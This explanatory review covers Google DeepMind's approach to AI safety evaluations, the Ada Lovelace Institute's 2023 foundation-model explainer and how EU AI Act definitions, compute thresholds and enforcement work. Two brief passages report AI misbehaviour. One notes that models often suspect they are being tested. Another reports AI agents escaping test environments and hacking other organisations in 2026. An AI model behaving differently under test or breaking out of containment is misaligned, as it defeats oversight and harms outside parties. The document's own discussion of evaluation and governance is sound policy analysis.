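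A safety evaluation is an empirical test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or effects for possible harm. Drawing mainly on their experience of testing Gemini Ultra, Weidinger and colleagues argue that companies should evaluate established harms, such as bias, privacy violations and risks to children, together with emerging risks, such as help with making biological weapons. The practical work turned out to be similar for both, although different groups of researchers often study them and public discussion sometimes treats AI ethics and AI safety as separate fields. Evaluators have to decide what to measure, design a valid test, build the software to run it and explain the results to the people who decide on a release.

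This is a good argument for sharing tools and expertise, but it doesn't mean the results are equally reliable. A company can compare its tests for bias with complaints and incidents after release, as Weidinger and colleagues recommend. It can't do much of this for biological weapons, where the aim is to prevent the first incident. The paper also doesn't compare joint and separate teams. Google DeepMind itself had one council for ethics and safety reviews and another for extreme risks.

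The company ran two kinds of evaluation. Development evaluations help the people building a model improve it. They can run these tests regularly on successive versions to see whether the model is getting safer and how it compares with similar models. Assurance evaluations inform the decision about whether to release the model. These use prompts that the development team can't see, and they cover the most critical kinds of harm.

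The hidden prompts address two well-known problems. One is data contamination, when test questions end up in the training data and the model can learn the answers. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. For example, if developers keep adjusting a model until it refuses 100 particular requests for dangerous advice, it may still answer a new one.

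The assurance evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues call "arm's-length" testing are separate from the development team but not from the company, so they are still first-party audits in the terms the institute used for platform audits. Hidden prompts make it harder to fit a model to a test, but they don't change the company's interest in releasing the model.

### Why test results may not carry over to real use

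External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in other settings. Achieving it is a serious problem for AI evaluations because most take place in controlled, rather artificial conditions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using more varied prompts, basing some on how customers already use the company's products, and recruiting people whose conversations can serve as test material. Privacy rules limit the use of customers' data, and any set of prompts will miss some of what people do after release.

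A translated test can fail even before this problem arises. An evaluator can translate English prompts about offensive stereotypes into another language, but the stereotypes may be different where that language is spoken. The model could then score well without being tested on the insults people there use.

A test of the model alone also can't show what its answers do to people. If a model gives someone false information, the person may believe it, notice the mistake or check elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want experiments with human users and studies of effects on society, the economy and the environment. In 2024 many safety evaluations still covered only text, but evaluators had begun to test whether models stereotype people in images. They asked about things a picture usually doesn't show, such as how educated the person in it is.

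Models now often suspect that someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

It's also difficult to choose when to test. Early in development, a company can change a model easily but knows little about its effects, while after release it knows much more but has less power to change it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and Weidinger and colleagues respond to it by testing at several points, from training to monitoring after release. *AI assurance?* covers a subject close to this, but Google DeepMind can test a model while still training it, which regulators and outside researchers usually can't do.

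### Who should do the testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models* project examined these limits from a policymaker's perspective. Private companies were leading most of the work on evaluation methods. The institute wanted to know what governments could learn from the results, and who should be responsible for testing in the supply chain, which consists of the organisations that supply data and those that build, host, adapt or use a model. In the project's main report, *Under the radar?* (2024), the institute concluded that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do, but can't establish on their own that the model, or a product built on it, is safe in real use.

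Weidinger and colleagues would probably agree with most of this. They also want evaluators to look beyond the model, and they suggest giving each part of the work to whoever is best placed to do it. The developer of a language model can check whether it gives dangerous medical advice, while a hospital can more easily find out whether its doctors follow that advice. Weidinger and colleagues also value outside evaluators, who can check a company's results and find gaps in its tests.

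The main difference is who controls the outside testing. Google DeepMind invited external organisations to evaluate Gemini Ultra, which let the company choose its testers. Weidinger and colleagues point out that outside testers need access before release, as well as computing power and help from the company's engineers. Publishing every test in full could also let the questions leak into training data. Weidinger and colleagues recommend technical arrangements that let outsiders test a model without getting unrestricted access to it.

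The institute wanted testing to depend less on companies' goodwill, and in *Under the radar?* it called for public support for independent evaluators, including regular access to models. It had argued similarly in the NHS project that real accountability requires an outside body that can judge an assessment. The NHS committee could refuse to release the scans, but Weidinger and colleagues describe no similar power for the outside testers of Gemini Ultra. In-house tests are still necessary because developers can run them while the model is easy to change, but they are a poor basis for letting a company certify its own safety.

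In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced that Google DeepMind would share models, data and ideas with the institute, a government body that had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023. The planned research includes ways to monitor a model's reasoning, the harm a model might do to someone's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and the effects of AI on jobs. The work on wellbeing and jobs could help narrow the gap that Weidinger and colleagues identified between testing a model and knowing how it affects people.

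Google DeepMind also had outside organisations such as Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode test its models, including Gemini 3. Its partner, a government institute, is probably freer to criticise than a contractor, and they plan to publish some findings jointly. But the partnership is based on a memorandum of understanding, and Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council still reviews the safety assessments.

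## What the 2023 explainer says about foundation models, and how it has aged

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU's planned AI Act, which defined "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" separately. The UK government had a Foundation Model Taskforce, and officials and companies had begun to talk about "frontier" models. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its explainer that July because the people about to write and apply rules for these models needed to agree on what these terms meant.

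The institute expected the language to change quickly and called the explainer a snapshot in time. It explained where terms came from when it could, because people often have reasons for preferring one term over another. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "artificial general intelligence" for something they hope to build.

### How the terms fit together

The Ada Lovelace Institute defines foundation models as AI models designed to produce a wide variety of outputs, such as translations, summaries and images. The institute treats "general-purpose AI" (GPAI) as a similar, overlapping term. It explains several others by how they relate to foundation models:

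| Term | Meaning in the explainer | Relation to foundation models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | AI for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will default | The contrasting category |
| Generative AI | AI that creates text, images, audio or video | Overlaps; a tool that only makes pictures of faces is generative but narrow |
| Large language model | A model with at least hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), trained on billions of words | The basis of most foundation models in 2023 |
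| Frontier model | A cutting-edge, powerful model | A subset that keeps changing |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that can do any task a human can, and more | A future technology |

The institute considers all these terms contested, especially "frontier" and "AGI". There was no agreed test for whether a model was at the frontier. People often used the amount of computing power used in training as a stand-in, mainly because they could measure it. Companies and researchers disagreed about the definition of AGI, and they were using the term to describe an ambition.

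### Why a shared base model deserves attention

The Ada Lovelace Institute gives two reasons for regulators to treat foundation models differently from narrow AI. The first is that their benefits and harms are harder to foresee, because nobody can list everything people will do with a model like GPT-4. By contrast, a regulator can check a bank's model for predicting loan defaults against the bank's loans. The second reason is that a flaw in the base model can spread to every product built on it. In 2022 a group of European civil society organisations warned that a single general-purpose system could underlie several hundred applications.

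GPT-4 is the institute's main example. Upstream, companies gather text and supply computing power, which OpenAI uses to train the model before giving other companies access to it. Downstream, Microsoft used the model for the search assistant Bing Chat. Duolingo used it for Duolingo Max, which lets language learners practise conversations and ask why an answer was wrong. Be My Eyes used it for Virtual Volunteer, an assistant for people who are blind or have low vision.

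If GPT-4 confidently states something false, someone using Bing Chat can check another website. A Duolingo learner may memorise a grammar rule that doesn't exist, because they don't know the language well enough to notice. A blind person who asks Be My Eyes which medicine they are holding may have no way to check the answer. OpenAI could reduce the problem for all three, but Be My Eyes is better placed to decide when its users need a human instead. The institute therefore wanted policymakers to regulate downstream developers and hosting companies as well as the original developer.

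The argument that flaws spread is sound, but improvements spread too, since one correction by OpenAI can help every product built on its model. Downstream developers can also catch some flaws before they reach anyone, or add new ones. In July 2024 the institute added "affected persons" to its diagram of the supply chain. The addition was useful because an AI system can affect people who never use it, such as job applicants when an employer uses it to sort applications.

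### API access and open release

Foundation model developers give different levels of access to their models. In 2023 Google DeepMind kept its Gato model inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude through an API, so customers could send requests to the models, and sometimes fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller, specialised dataset), without getting a copy. Hugging Face's BLOOM was an open release that anyone could download and modify under its licence.

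The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a flaw in a foundation model can spread whether customers use the model through an API or download it, but says little about how that choice affects what can be done about the flaw. With an API, the developer can correct the model for everyone at once or cut off a customer who misuses it. However, customers have to send their data to the developer and accept its changes to the model. A hospital that downloads an open model can keep patients' data on its own computers, but the developer can't recall that copy if someone finds a serious flaw.

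### The risks the explainer leaves out

Someone who read only the explainer would learn that foundation models can cause harm, but not much about which harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute filled this gap in October 2023 with a policy briefing on foundation models in the public sector. It took its six categories of risk from a 2022 paper by DeepMind researchers led by Laura Weidinger, who later co-led the Google DeepMind paper on safety evaluations. Most of the examples here come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's longer review of the same subject:

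- **Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion:** a public service chatbot works badly in less common languages, so refugees get worse help.
- **Information hazards:** a model leaks private data, or guesses a job applicant's religion from a cover letter.
- **Misinformation:** a chatbot gives someone false information, and they fail to claim a benefit they are entitled to.
- **Malicious uses:** someone floods a public consultation with fake responses.
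- **Human–computer interaction harms:** an official trusts a flawed summary because the system sounds so fluent.
- **Automation, access and environmental harms:** the model damages the environment or the economy, for example by displacing workers.

At the time, some civil servants were using ChatGPT informally, but authorised use had not gone beyond demonstrations and prototypes. The institute called the claimed benefits unproven and advised public bodies to compare a foundation model with alternatives such as a narrow system or a human employee. It also recommended small pilots and independent audits of every foundation model in the public sector. It cited Brennan's *AI assurance?* to support its view that compulsory audits would help an auditing industry grow in the UK.

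### Where the explainer is wrong

The explainer's most important mistake is implying that companies build applications by fine-tuning models. Many developers only send the model a prompt. A language-learning company, for example, can send a student's sentence through the API with an instruction to act as a patient French tutor, without changing any of the model's parameters. The institute's October review correctly says that applications often use models ["without substantial modification"](Ada Lovelace Institute).

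 The difference matters to regulators, because EU law treats a company that retrains a model differently from one that only uses it.

The explainer also contains smaller mistakes. The institute calls DALL·E "unimodal", but DALL·E turns text into images, and according to the glossary, unimodal models take prompts in the same form as their output. The institute also lists Meta's Spark as a foundation model behind Instagram filters, but Spark was a toolkit for making augmented-reality effects. Elsewhere, the institute attributes many of these filters to an older technique that doesn't need a foundation model.

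### Stanford's definition and the EU's

Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term "foundation model" in 2021 to mean a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Such models generally learn through self-supervision, for example by predicting missing words, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The institute quotes Stanford's definition, but its own puts more weight on the variety of outputs. Google's BERT fits Stanford's definition better than the institute's. Developers have adapted it to many tasks, including searching biomedical papers, but it is mainly good at analysing text, so its outputs are fairly limited.

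*What are Foundation Models?*, a more recent glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts more emphasis on size and says that these models typically have billions of parameters.

The explainer takes its definition of GPAI from the European Parliament's draft, which describes a system that people can use for many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". EU lawmakers dropped this wording. The final Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The final definition is better because companies now design models for many uses on purpose.

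The Act also separates a GPAI model from a GPAI system, a product based on such a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system based on the model GPT-4. Lawmakers wanted the distinction for legal certainty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. The explainer is inconsistent about this, calling a foundation model a type of AI system in one place and an AI model in another. The institute updated its diagram in July 2024, after lawmakers had signed the Act, but left the old definition in place.

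### How the EU decides which models count

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rough numerical test. A model probably counts as GPAI if it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

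Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The explainer's description of a large language model is much broader. It would include a model with 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, which would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the EU's threshold.

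The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions to its threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not GPAI, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can still count as GPAI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*.

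Companies that provide GPAI models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

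According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes a GPAI provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a company like Duolingo would normally be responsible for its product but not for the underlying model. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. But "open source" has a stricter meaning here than in the explainer, and excludes models whose licences ban commercial use or limit the number of users.

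### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). European Commission officials say in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that they prefer to start with technical discussions with companies. They may also be short of staff, since a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the planned staffing and budget inadequate.

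The first big test of the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) may depend on how the Act defines a GPAI model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, but so far the Commission has only asked the companies for information. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and some lawyers doubt that the rules cover incidents during testing. But under the Commission's guidelines, a GPAI provider's duties begin when a model's main training run starts. If the research exclusion applies, the rules would not cover some of the most serious incidents so far.

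### Which term prevails now

EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Journalists still use "foundation model" as a synonym, as in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

The UK has no equivalent law that settles which term to use. By October 2023 the government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, a sign that its attention was moving to the most capable models. "Foundation model" is still used in explanatory writing, including a June 2026 guide by the law firm RPC, which gives "general purpose AI" as an alternative. The institute's main term is therefore still easy to understand in the UK, but anyone working on EU compliance needs the Act's terms.

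### "Frontier" and AGI in late 2026

The institute's remarks on "frontier" have aged well. There is still no agreed test for which models count as frontier, and GPT-4 no longer does. The institute also described compute as only a temporary guide to capability, and the EU's 10²⁵ compute threshold, which dates from 2023, has run into this problem. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Conversely, a very capable model could stay below the threshold if it were trained more efficiently.

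The remarks on AGI have aged worse. The institute wrote that no existing model could be defined as AGI, but this was already doubtful under one of the definitions it quoted. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe AGI as handling a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance", which GPT-4 arguably did in 2023 and today's best models clearly do. Today's models also come much closer to meeting the definition from Microsoft researchers, which requires reasoning, planning and learning from experience at human level or above. The institute is still right under the strictest definition in the explainer, which covers every task a human can perform, because that includes physical work.

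The institute also suggested that most AI systems at the time were "artificial narrow intelligence", trained for specific tasks. Foundation models are too general for that category but, in the institute's view, fall short of AGI, so they have no obvious place in this classification.

### Who has reused the explainer

The Ada Lovelace Institute itself has reused the explainer more than anyone else. Its public-sector briefing refers readers to the explainer for more detail, and its project on evaluating foundation models repeats the explainer's note on terminology. A copy of the briefing is on the California State Senate's website, though that doesn't show whether any legislator used it.

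*Artificial intelligence*, an introduction to AI in public services by the UK think tank Institute for Government, cites the explainer when it describes foundation models as the technology underlying general-purpose AI. It credits the explainer to "Jones E", although the explainer is unsigned.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Foundation models*, a glossary entry for aid workers, credits both Stanford and the institute but, unlike either source, defines foundation models as a type of generative AI. The institute treats the two categories as overlapping, and under Stanford's definition a model that only analyses text or images can be a foundation model.
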